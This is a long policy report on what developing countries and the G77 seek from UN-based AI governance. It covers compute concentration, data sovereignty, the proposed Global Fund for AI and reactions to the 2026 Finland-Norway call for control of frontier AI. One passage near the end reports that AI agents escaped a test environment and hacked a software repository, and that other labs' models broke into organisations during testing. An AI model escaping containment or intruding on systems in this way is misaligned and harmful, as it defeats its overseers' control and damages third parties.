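# What developing countries seek from international AI governance

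## Late-entrant states and the idea of a licence to train frontier AI

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, institutions and technical standards through which states try to manage the technology together. Much of it now runs through the United Nations (UN), where developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for help with skills, institutions, infrastructure and research. A year later it set up a scientific panel and a recurring Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In UN negotiations, "developing countries" and "Global South" both refer to the states that present themselves as developing. Most of them belong to the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc represented by a single rotating chair.

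Some proposals for a treaty on advanced AI would create a licence to train the most powerful models and grant it to only a few states, giving developing countries something new to seek. The states without a licence would be late entrants, meaning those with no developer at the frontier of AI when the agreement takes effect. Late entrants and the Global South are overlapping but different groups. China negotiates alongside the G77 and has some of the world's leading developers, while Portugal has none and is not considered a developing country.

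### Frontier training, and who can do it

Frontier training means training a general-purpose model with about as much computing power as the most capable models of the day. The developer runs huge quantities of text, code and images through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The threshold rises as the most capable models use more computing power, so a training run that counted as frontier training in 2023 would not count now.

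Cost is the obvious barrier to training frontier AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. Even a government with that much money would depend on a very narrow supply chain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts appointed by the General Assembly, describes the bottlenecks in its preliminary report of July 2026. ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC the market for making leading chips, and Nvidia the market for designing AI chips, each with a share of 80% or more. Engineers are also scarce. Access to existing frontier models increasingly helps developers produce the next generation, so a newcomer starts further behind each year.

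Few countries overcome all of these obstacles. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so probably even fewer countries produce frontier models than these counts suggest.

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, has a similar distribution. The Panel reported that in 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries 10%. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which dates them to March 2025 and warns that its data set has low coverage. It also notes that a cluster's location does not determine who owns it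 or who can use it, since many owners sell time on their clusters through the cloud.

A newer estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI, starts from customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. These shares are rough. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch AI data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

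Either way, the remainder includes Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf monarchies, so it is not the Global South's share. The columnist Imran Khalid, in the Mail & Guardian, put Latin America and Africa together at under 3% of the world's capacity. He gave no source, so the number is best read as an order of magnitude.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Applying Epoch's shares to that total leaves about 3 million for some 190 countries, though this mixes two data sets. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state that stopped buying chips would lose about 70% of its share of the world total within a year.

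Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But it also notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses outside the frontier laboratories. So a country can own a lot of compute without training any frontier models, while a company with enough money can train them on rented chips.

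A tiered international licensing scheme would set thresholds, in compute or measured capability, and impose heavier duties above each one. Small training runs would be unrestricted. Above the first threshold, a developer might have to register the run and submit the model for testing. Above the highest, it would need a training licence that only some states or firms could get, so nearly every state would begin without one. The scheme would still need those states to cooperate, because a data centre in a country outside the agreement could host a run that the scheme forbids. They would want something in return for their consent. If they mainly want to train frontier models, a scheme that reserves the top tier takes away what they value most, and compensating them will be difficult or impossible. If they mainly want something else, the licence holders may be able to supply it.

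### Six things a government might put first

The candidates are compute, data, local capacity, affordable access to models, a share in frontier development, and a say in making the rules.

The argument for compute is as much about independence as about output. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that countries increasingly need compute within their own borders for autonomy, leverage and national security.

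Complaints about data concern both exclusion and extraction. AI developers serve a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although the UN Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have the digital and social foundations for inclusion. On extraction, Danish (2026) argued in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that large AI companies take data out of developing countries, process it abroad and keep the profit. He wanted the Panel to calculate how much value leaves this way.

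Local capacity depends on conditions more basic than AI. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access and that an estimated 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad.

Affordable access can come through subscriptions and paid connections to a foreign company's model, or through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt them. The Panel noted that one advantage of open weights is that the producer cannot revoke access later, which matters a good deal to a dependent state.

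A share in frontier development means taking part in the training itself, through a national developer or a stake in a joint one. The Panel thought that developing AI now takes so much money, energy and talent that countries may need to form coalitions to pool them. On having a say in the rules, the Panel cited a count by the UN's trade and development body that found 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

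Each aim should leave different traces in what a government says, signs and pays for.

| Aim put first | Would say | Would sign | Would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI infrastructure sits in too few countries | Chip-supply deals, concessional loans, regional data-centre projects | Chips, data centres, power supply, cloud contracts |
| Data | Our languages are missing; foreign firms profit from our data | Rules on data leaving the country, revenue-sharing agreements | Language data sets, national data stores |
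| Local capacity | Skills and institutions come before everything else | Training programmes, technology-transfer clauses | Universities, scholarships, connectivity, regulators |
| Affordable model access | Nobody should be able to cut us off; keep models open | Price concessions, guarantees of supply, commitments to open weights | Subscriptions, adaptation of open models |
| Share in frontier development | We must build the most capable models ourselves | Joint training consortia; no treaty that freezes the present leaders in place | A developer with a budget on the frontier scale |
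| Say in the rules | Decisions on AI belong in a forum where every state sits | Bodies with universal membership | Diplomats, technical experts, seats on standards committees |

(Technology transfer, in the table, is the passing on of know-how, equipment or rights, often on concessional terms.)

Some of these traces are poor evidence of which aim a government is pursuing. A new data centre is consistent with both the first aim and the fifth, but the government may simply have accepted a foreign investor's offer. Training programmes are inexpensive and uncontroversial, so almost every government will sign up to them whatever its main aim. A government's budget is the best test for the fifth aim, because frontier training costs so much more than anything else in the table that serious spending on it would be hard to hide.

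Danish is a programme officer at the South Centre, an intergovernmental policy institute that developing countries set up. In his paper, he asked for access to AI models (frontier models in particular), finance for infrastructure, technology transfer, skills, a larger share of the value of data, and better representation where rules are made. He did not ask for a part in training frontier models. The paper gives his own views, not those of the Centre's member states, so it is only weak evidence of what governments want.

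### Three wishes about building models

"We want our own AI" can express at least three different wishes, and a licensing scheme would treat them very differently.

A government may want to train frontier models now. Clear signs of this would be a budget in the billions, long-term contracts for chips and power, and a named developer or consortium. A licensing scheme would immediately conflict with this goal because the government would not have a licence.

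A state may instead want to keep the legal right to train frontier models later. Even a state with no data centres and no plans for any can sincerely want this, since keeping the right requires no spending today. Such a state would probably resist permanent caps, demand review clauses, or appeal to "policy space", the UN term for a state's freedom to choose its own development policy. The terms of an agreement can ease this wish, though not the wish to train now. A government that would refuse a permanent ban might accept a cap that expires after ten years, or a published process for new countries to qualify.

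A late-entrant state may instead want to build smaller models for its own languages, health service or farmers. These cost far less than frontier models. The data set behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) starts at 10²³ operations of training compute, which corresponds to a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A billion-dollar run costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as the cheapest models on that list. Many governments could afford to train a model at the cheap end of the list, and adapting an existing open-weight model costs even less. Khalid called building general language models from scratch a losing proposition for capital-scarce countries, and would put the money into crop prediction, water management and medical diagnosis instead.

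Whether licences would affect this third wish depends on what the thresholds measure and where they are set. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, matched it on several benchmarks, though not all, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer models have since passed it. A compute threshold would exempt a model like OLMo, but a capability threshold might cover it, and might cover more small national models each year as training methods improve, unless the drafters kept raising it. A minister who promises a national language model appears to have expressed only this third wish, and the promise alone is not enough evidence of a plan to train frontier models.

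### Limits of the evidence

No licensing regime for frontier AI training exists, so no government has had to choose between a licence and an alternative. All evidence of what late-entrant states prefer is therefore indirect, and each kind has its own weakness.

Texts from blocs are compromises. A G77 position contains what well over a hundred governments could accept, including China, a frontier power with interests of its own. If such a text leaves out frontier training, the members may not care about it or may disagree about it. In speeches, ministers can call for equality in AI without funding it. National strategies look more considered, but consultants, donors or UN agencies may have helped to write them, so the priorities may be partly theirs. The strategies also come from a skewed sample of countries. By the UN count that the Panel cites, fewer than a third of developing countries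 have one, and Okolo and Raji found that about 13 African countries had a strategy or a draft by July 2025, out of 55 African Union members.

Economists would look at a government's revealed preferences, meaning how it spends its money, instead of its stated ones. Spending is a useful but limited guide because it also reflects what a government can afford. A poor state that spends nothing on frontier training may want it badly but know that it cannot pay. Spending can also depend on what foreign lenders and companies offer.

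A government's silence about training licences is hard to interpret. The government may not care, or nobody in the ministry may have considered the matter. It may also take the freedom to train for granted, since people seldom ask for permission to do what no law forbids. The 118 countries missing from the main discussions are silent simply because they are not taking part. Even the Panel's preliminary report did not take up training licences. Mentions of licences can also mislead, because the word appears in documents that have nothing to do with restricting who may train frontier AI. Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, for instance, contains licensing requirements, but they are domestic rules for AI and robotics.

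A government's reply to a concrete offer would be far better evidence, because it would show what the government wants in return for staying below a threshold, or which terms would make it refuse. Without such replies, the closest substitutes are cases where governments had to respond to a specific proposal to slow or control frontier AI, and deals in which they gave something up to get chips, models or training.

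## What developing countries ask for jointly at the United Nations

During 2026 the G77 has had a forum in which to say what it wants from AI governance. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Diplomats in New York had been discussing its agenda since January. Uruguay chairs the G77 in 2026, so its delegation spoke for the whole bloc.

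The Group made six statements in this process between January and July, all titled *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (G77, 2026). It spoke on 13 January and 8 April about the design of the Dialogue, on 12 February when the General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 8 May and 13 May about the Dialogue's themes, and on 6–7 July in Geneva.

### Six statements, counted by aim

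The table shows how each of the six statements addresses the six aims a government might put first. "Named" means the Group asked for the thing itself or complained of lacking it. "General" means it used only a broader term, such as "infrastructure" instead of compute, or "access to AI" instead of models. A dash means it did not raise the matter.

| Aim | 13 Jan | 12 Feb | 8 Apr | 8 May | 13 May | 6–7 Jul | Named in |
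|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | general | – | general | named | general | named | 2 of 6 |
| Data | – | named | – | named | – | named | 3 of 6 |
| Local capacity | named | named | named | named | named | named | 6 of 6 |
| Affordable model access | general | general | – | named | general | general | 1 of 6 |
| Share in frontier development | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 of 6 |
| Say in the rules | named | named | named | named | named | named | 6 of 6 |

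Some of these cells are judgement calls. In July, for instance, the Group listed models among the things that remain concentrated in a few hands, but its requests mentioned only "technology", so the cell is marked "general". Other cells are much clearer, because the Group raised local capacity and a say in the rules every time and never asked for a share in frontier development.

The agenda explains part of the pattern. The United Nations had divided the Dialogue into four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. On 8 May the Group covered the first two themes and named compute, data and models. On 13 May it covered safety and human rights and named none of the three. The change of topic is a more likely reason than a change in members' priorities. The 8 April meeting was mostly about procedure, which accounts for the gaps in its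 column.

A count also leaves out how specific each request was. The most precise requests in the series are about taking part in meetings. On 8 April the Group asked for an update on the travel support that the Assembly had encouraged donors to fund, and asked whether there would be interpretation and how delegations would register to speak. It also asked the organisers to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small. It never specified a number of chips, a price or a location for compute, and none of the six statements contains a sum of money.

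### Access to models, and the terms of technology transfer

The 8 May statement has the fullest list of requests. The Group called for better access to data, computing resources, foundational models (large general models that others adapt to particular uses) and digital public goods (software, data and models that anyone may use freely). It wanted this access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". It also asked for broadband, energy, multilingual AI, support for local knowledge, and predictable funding.

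"Non-discriminatory", the least obvious word in that list, covers being cut off as well as price. A company that charges everyone the same price might still refuse customers in certain countries, and a government might forbid it to sell there. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a related worry, that countries rely on foreign technologies they neither develop nor fully control, and face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

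The Group raises technology transfer throughout the series, but the terms change. In January it wanted transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". On 8 May it wanted "fair and equitable terms", and on 13 May "concessional and preferential terms", meaning below the market price. In July it mentioned technology transfer without stating any terms.

The value of the request for technology transfer depends on its terms. In 2024 the General Assembly settled on transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology set the price or decline to sell. Concessional terms would require someone to pay the difference in price. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) went further than the Group ever did by asking governments to make the sharing of knowledge and technology mandatory. It did not explain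 who would compel a private company to hand over its know-how, or under what law.

By the time ministers met in Geneva, the Group had turned its requests into four priorities. The first was to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, moving past one-off training courses to support universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations. The second was to put into operation the voluntary financing that the UN Secretary-General had outlined the year before. The third was to make the Dialogue a place where governments find partners, expertise and technical help as well as exchange views. The fourth was coherence across the UN, with the Scientific Panel supplying evidence, the Dialogue giving political direction, and the agencies providing practical support.

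These are modest goals, and three of them concern how the UN works. In Geneva the Group did not repeat several of its sharper points from the spring, including its call for access to foundational models, its objection to restrictions on technology flows, and its request for concessional terms. Perhaps it softened its tone because it was asking for voluntary contributions in front of the governments that might make them. Or members may have been unable to agree on the stronger wording for a ministerial meeting. The texts do not show which explanation is right.

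### Data as a sovereign resource

The Group asked for access to data, which its members lack, and for more control over the data they have, two requests that are in some tension. On 8 May it recalled the idea of "Data for Development", which treats data as a strategic asset for development as well as a commercial good. In July it saw merit in exploring the idea further, which in UN diplomacy falls well short of a proposal.

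The South Centre was blunter in Geneva, where the first of its seven recommendations was to categorise AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others mine their national data and share fairly in the benefits. The wording recalls the doctrine of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which the General Assembly declared in 1962 when newly independent states wanted authority over foreign mining and oil companies.

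The comparison with minerals is imperfect because a company can copy a text in Swahili or Quechua any number of times, and much of what is useful for training is already on the public web or in existing data sets. A state could still control the data it holds, such as health records, land registers, satellite images and the archives of public broadcasters. It could sell or license these, or demand something in return for them. The demand is therefore more practical for government data than for "national data" in general, and the South Centre did not say which it meant.

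This also conflicts somewhat with the request, four items later, to promote open-source AI. Developers of open models need data too, and a rule that restricts collection by a large American company would also restrict a university group in Nairobi unless the drafters exempted it.

Although data does not compete with frontier training for the same money, a government that believes foreign companies are profiting from its data may ask for a share of that profit in return for joining an agreement. Licence holders could provide that revenue.

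### The UN texts behind the statements

Much of what the G77 said in 2026 came from texts the General Assembly had already adopted. The earliest of these is the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. Its June 2024 draft, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists China and 27 other sponsors, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Cuba and Iran.

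In that draft, the sponsors asked states to provide training, technical assistance, financing and help with national strategies. They also suggested voluntary joint international research laboratories. Of the UN texts, this proposal comes closest to a shared developer, though the sponsors did not connect the laboratories to frontier models. A preamble clause more directly relevant to licensing says that Member States "should enjoy equal opportunities" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI, while respecting intellectual property.

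The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration by the Assembly. In it, governments agreed to set up the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. In the paragraph on financing, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces, they stressed investment by the private sector and philanthropy, and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". An expert body appointed by the Secretary-General had recommended a Global Fund on AI, but governments asked him only to take that recommendation into account.

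In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Panel and the Dialogue through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, including safe AI, human rights, open models, and building high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. It excluded military uses. The list does not include deciding who may train which models, but a delegation could raise that under the broad topic of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

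The Assembly also kept the Dialogue small. It meets for up to two days a year, relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and ends with a summary that the co-chairs write themselves. Governments might first negotiate a text in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult them on "common understandings" about priorities, as an input to the review of the Compact. During that review the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

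The G77's statements reuse what diplomats call "agreed language", wording that governments have already accepted, because nobody needs to negotiate it again. On 13 January, the Group's paragraph on missing infrastructure and skills followed the preamble of the 2024 resolution almost word for word, and its description of the Dialogue came straight from resolution 79/325. The 8 May statement opens with a sentence close to one in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq read out as the Group's chair at the launch of the Dialogue. A repeated phrase may therefore reflect strong feeling, or only the convenience of reusing old text. New wording is better evidence of strong feeling, because somebody had to propose it and everybody else had to accept it.

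By that test, the 8 May call for access to foundational models carries some weight, as do the 13 May objection to standards and the Group's complaint on 8 April that the organisers had left out the environmental impact of AI. The Group pointed out that data centres use energy and water, and that the critical minerals for the hardware often come from the Global South.

### The Global Fund for AI, and how much money it has

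The Global Fund is the only joint demand with a proposed dollar amount, which came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and not from the G77. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion.

The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have weak infrastructure, few experts and little usable data. Tier 1 countries run pilot projects and have basic compute in universities or government institutions. Tier 2 countries have national data centres or similar resources, and tier 3 countries use AI widely across the economy. Only tier 4 countries train large foundation models.

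Guterres designed the Fund to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years, and perhaps some to tier 2. The money would pay for what the report calls a minimum irreducible capacity: some compute, data and skills, the ability to reuse models that others have trained, a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. Tier 4 countries would seek money elsewhere, often from private investors and lenders.

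If the Fund divided its initial money evenly among the 92 vulnerable states the report counts (least developed, landlocked developing and small island states), each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That would pay for a modest computing centre and some training, or for a small language model. Even at its upper limit, the whole Fund would cover only about three frontier training runs at the forecast 2027 price of $1 billion each, which is too little for a serious bid for a place at the frontier.

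In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his range, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the sum was under 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. When the Dialogue opened in Geneva five months later, he promised to submit his recommendations for the Fund "shortly". According to an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he also contrasted nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure the previous year with public money for AI in developing countries, which he called a rounding error.

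Guterres announced no pledges to the Fund in that speech, and the G77 mentioned none in its own, so the Geneva opening produced no public pledges toward the $3 billion sought. Guterres did report that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, which costs donors much less.

The plans for raising the money are voluntary too. They include a donation by technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, bonds backed by future donor payments, and debt relief in exchange for spending on AI. The report cites as a success the charge on airline tickets that helps finance Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than Guterres wants at the outset.

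On 8 April the Group complained that the Fund seemed to be missing from the co-chairs' plan for the Dialogue. On 8 May it asked for "strengthened financing mechanisms", and in July for the "voluntary financing options" in the Secretary-General's report, but it did not name the Fund either time. Perhaps its members cared more about getting the money than about which institution handled it. The Group may also have seen little point in pressing for the Fund by name, since a fund with voluntary contributions can't start without donors.

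### What came out of Geneva

The co-chairs of the Dialogue, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the meeting. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, reports that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations took part. It also reports calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The co-chairs describe access to AI as a starting point and say that developing countries also need the capacity to develop, shape and govern it.

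The abstract of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions still determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection at every stage. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, and none of the four covers who may train the most capable models.

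The G77's influence on the co-chairs' summary is easy to see, since "capacity, not access alone" is close to what its delegation had said in the hall. But the summary records what two ambassadors heard, and no government is committed to it. It is useful as evidence mostly because the co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, agreed on the description. Chatham House reports another outcome, a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing governance initiatives. It expects this to strengthen the collective position of countries other than the United States and China, but not to counter the dominance of those two.

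Individual governments spoke more plainly than the G77. Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, opened the session on opportunities. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*, he argued that middle- and low-income economies "can't even aspire" to do AI the way the big economies do, and that even the big economies can't keep it up for long. He wanted smaller AI, adapted to the people who use it in Africa, Latin America and small islands. One minister doesn't speak for the G77, and Gabon is a small country, but the Group's statements give no sign that any member had so flatly ruled out pursuing frontier AI.

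At the same session, President Alar Karis of Estonia, a rich country that entered AI late, described a similar choice. He said Estonia was too small to build its own AI platform for schools, so it worked with OpenAI and Google, which made a special version for Estonian pupils. Estonia is not part of the Global South, so the preference for adapting someone else's model may have as much to do with a country's size as with its income.

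### How close the Group came to asking for frontier training

None of the six statements contains a request for a training licence, the right to train frontier models, or a stake in a joint frontier developer. Several passages come close, though, and a negotiator could use them to argue either way.

In January the Group wanted international rules that enable developing countries to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities", and a month later it spoke of "technological autonomy". It does not seem to have been asking for national frontier laboratories, though both phrases could cover them. Both times it went on to ask for financing, capacity-building and technology transfer. It also expected the autonomy to come from the Panel's impartial scientific advice, which is unlikely to lead to a billion-dollar training run.

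On 8 May, the Group declared that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI, and called for technology transfer, domestic innovation, joint research, and AI applications adapted to local needs. The Secretary-General's financing report contains a similar warning that countries risk becoming merely consumers of AI or suppliers of resources for it. Guterres's proposed remedy was the minimum capacity that the Fund would pay for. A country can become more than a mere consumer without a frontier model of its own, for example by adapting an open-weight model for its clinics and selling the result to its neighbours.

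In July the Group said that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape technology, "to develop it, govern it, adapt it to national contexts". "Develop" could mean building anything from a chatbot in Guaraní to a model with trillions of parameters. The smaller meaning seems more likely because governing and adapting technology, which the Group lists next, don't require a frontier model, but this is an inference from context.

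Silence about licences is weak evidence by itself, but on 8 April the Group listed subjects missing from the agenda, including the Global Fund, the environment, jobs, sanctions and the accountability of technology companies. If the Group had wanted a share in frontier training above all else, that list would have been an obvious place to mention it.

The passage on restrictions is a more serious obstacle to designing a licensing scheme. On 8 May the Group said that measures restricting technology flows, or putting undue constraints on access to knowledge and innovation, "risk widening the AI divide and must be carefully examined". It probably meant export controls on chips and what the UN calls unilateral coercive measures, which are sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. But the wording would also cover a licensing scheme, because stopping unlicensed training would require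 inspectors to know where large numbers of chips are, and exporters might have to refuse some orders.

Other demands would also affect the scheme's design. A permanent list of licensed countries would be hard to justify under the "equal opportunities" clause of the 2024 resolution, but published criteria that any state could try to meet would fit the wording, even if few states ever met them. The resolution isn't binding, but diplomats would quote it. On 13 May the Group objected to technical standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement, and that objection would apply to registration and testing duties in the lower tiers, where the small national developers are. If the scheme stopped companies from publishing the weights of strong models, developing countries would lose models they now adapt for free. The South Centre values open-source AI partly because it keeps a country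 from depending on a single supplier.

Each of these points concerns a problem outside the top tier. A scheme could withhold the frontier licence from nearly all G77 members and still satisfy much of what they asked for in 2026, provided that they still received chips for ordinary uses, good models and money. A place in the top tier would do little for a country that couldn't buy the chips to use it.

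The Group's statements even show some support for binding rules. On 8 May it argued that voluntary approaches alone are not enough to deal with systemic risks, and on 13 May it wanted stronger accountability for technology companies. A treaty that put legal duties on frontier developers would address both points if governments negotiated it at the UN with developing countries taking part. That condition may be the hardest to meet. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in September the White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance.

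### What the bloc's wording conceals

G77 members compromise while drafting a joint text. The chair's delegation circulates a draft, and a sentence that one member strongly opposes tends to be cut or made vaguer.

China's position affects what the Group says jointly. On 8 May the Group complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, computing power and technology. In UN usage the North means the developed countries, so the complaint passes over China, despite its share of the world's compute. In January the Group asked for technology transfer, in particular from developed countries, and China counts itself as a developing one. Civil society groups, which don't face this constraint, named American and Chinese corporations together as the dominant powers in a joint statement to the Dialogue, summarised in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and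 the Global South Alliance*.

The language on restrictions probably has a similar origin. American controls on chip exports hit China harder than they hit most G77 members, and sanctions matter most to countries such as Cuba and Iran. All three sponsored the 2024 resolution, whose preamble has a milder version of the same complaint. Countries like Malawi or Paraguay are more likely to be kept from buying advanced chips mainly by the price. They lose nothing by accepting the sentence, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how strongly they feel. If a licensing scheme came up for negotiation, the members who care about restrictions could be few but very determined.

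Joint drafting can also hide the ambitions of individual members. Some G77 members are building large data centres and might want to be among the countries developing frontier AI, but they have no reason to ask the Group to demand this for them, since they would be competing with other members for the same few places. Joint texts suit demands that can benefit every member at once, such as funds, training and a greater say in decisions. Even if three or four members badly wanted a licence to train frontier models, which only a few could hold, the request would probably never reach the chair's draft, and they would make it in their own name or in private.

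The members' separate speeches in September were already more pointed than anything in the series. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI but also warned against using pacing as a form of "gatekeeping".

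## What individual governments said about slowing and controlling frontier AI

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, warned about gatekeeping on 23 September 2026, during the UN's high-level week. Each year during that week, heads of state and government speak for their countries in the General Assembly's General Debate. In 2026 they met just after the people who build frontier AI had asked for it to slow down. No other event has come as close to directly testing how developing countries would respond to proposed limits.

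The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts the events leading up to the call. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development.

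Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, although a few observers also speak. The increase reflects little more than AI's growing fame, because the earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rahman said that many delegations treated AI as a question of who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm. A government can raise all of these questions without taking a position on how fast frontier AI should advance.

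The test had two other weaknesses. Nobody proposed a licensing scheme, so governments were responding to a general idea of slowing down. They also knew that the United States was unlikely to agree to such a scheme. President Trump had called AI risks a "hoax" and told the Assembly they were vastly overblown. Ministers could therefore support or oppose limits without expecting to be bound by them soon.

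### The Finland-Norway call

The only text put forward that week came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, who launched it on 21 September, the day before the first speeches. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text.

The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks. They asked governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. They asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

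The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the statement as a push for binding safety measures. The signatories want mandatory testing but made no binding commitments themselves. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement specifies no technical thresholds and sets up no agency. It also doesn't propose a slowdown.

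It also falls short of a training licence. Testing before deployment happens after training, so a company could fully meet the first request without asking anyone's permission to train. The proposed institution would call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what the meeting could decide. The signatories also said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries "in access to the benefits of AI". That wording covers the use of AI and gives no assurance to latecomer states that want to build frontier models.

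*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He probably had inspections in mind. But the IAEA's best-known inspections enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, bars all other members from having them, and promises those members access to peaceful nuclear technology. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. A licensing scheme for frontier AI would have a similar structure, so the comparison could put off India and Pakistan even though it reassures Norway.

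At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries backed the text, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Two of the 22 were Finnish, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, which suggests one more government had joined. The list stayed open to others.

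Five of the 20 launch countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They make up fewer than one in twenty of the G77's members, and Bahrain, Singapore and the UAE are rich. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye also signed. None of the three belongs to the G77, but the UN lists Kazakhstan and Moldova as landlocked developing countries, and Türkiye is a middle-income country. No leader from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch, and the only two from Africa were William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa.

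### What signing shows

Signing placed little burden on Kenya and South Africa. Neither has a frontier developer, so the testing duties would fall on companies elsewhere, most of them American or Chinese. Both countries would gain from the second request, which would help them evaluate models, and both would expect a seat in any institution that UN members created. A government with no interest in frontier training would sign on those terms, and so would one that hoped to train a frontier model in ten years, because nothing in the text would prevent it from doing so.

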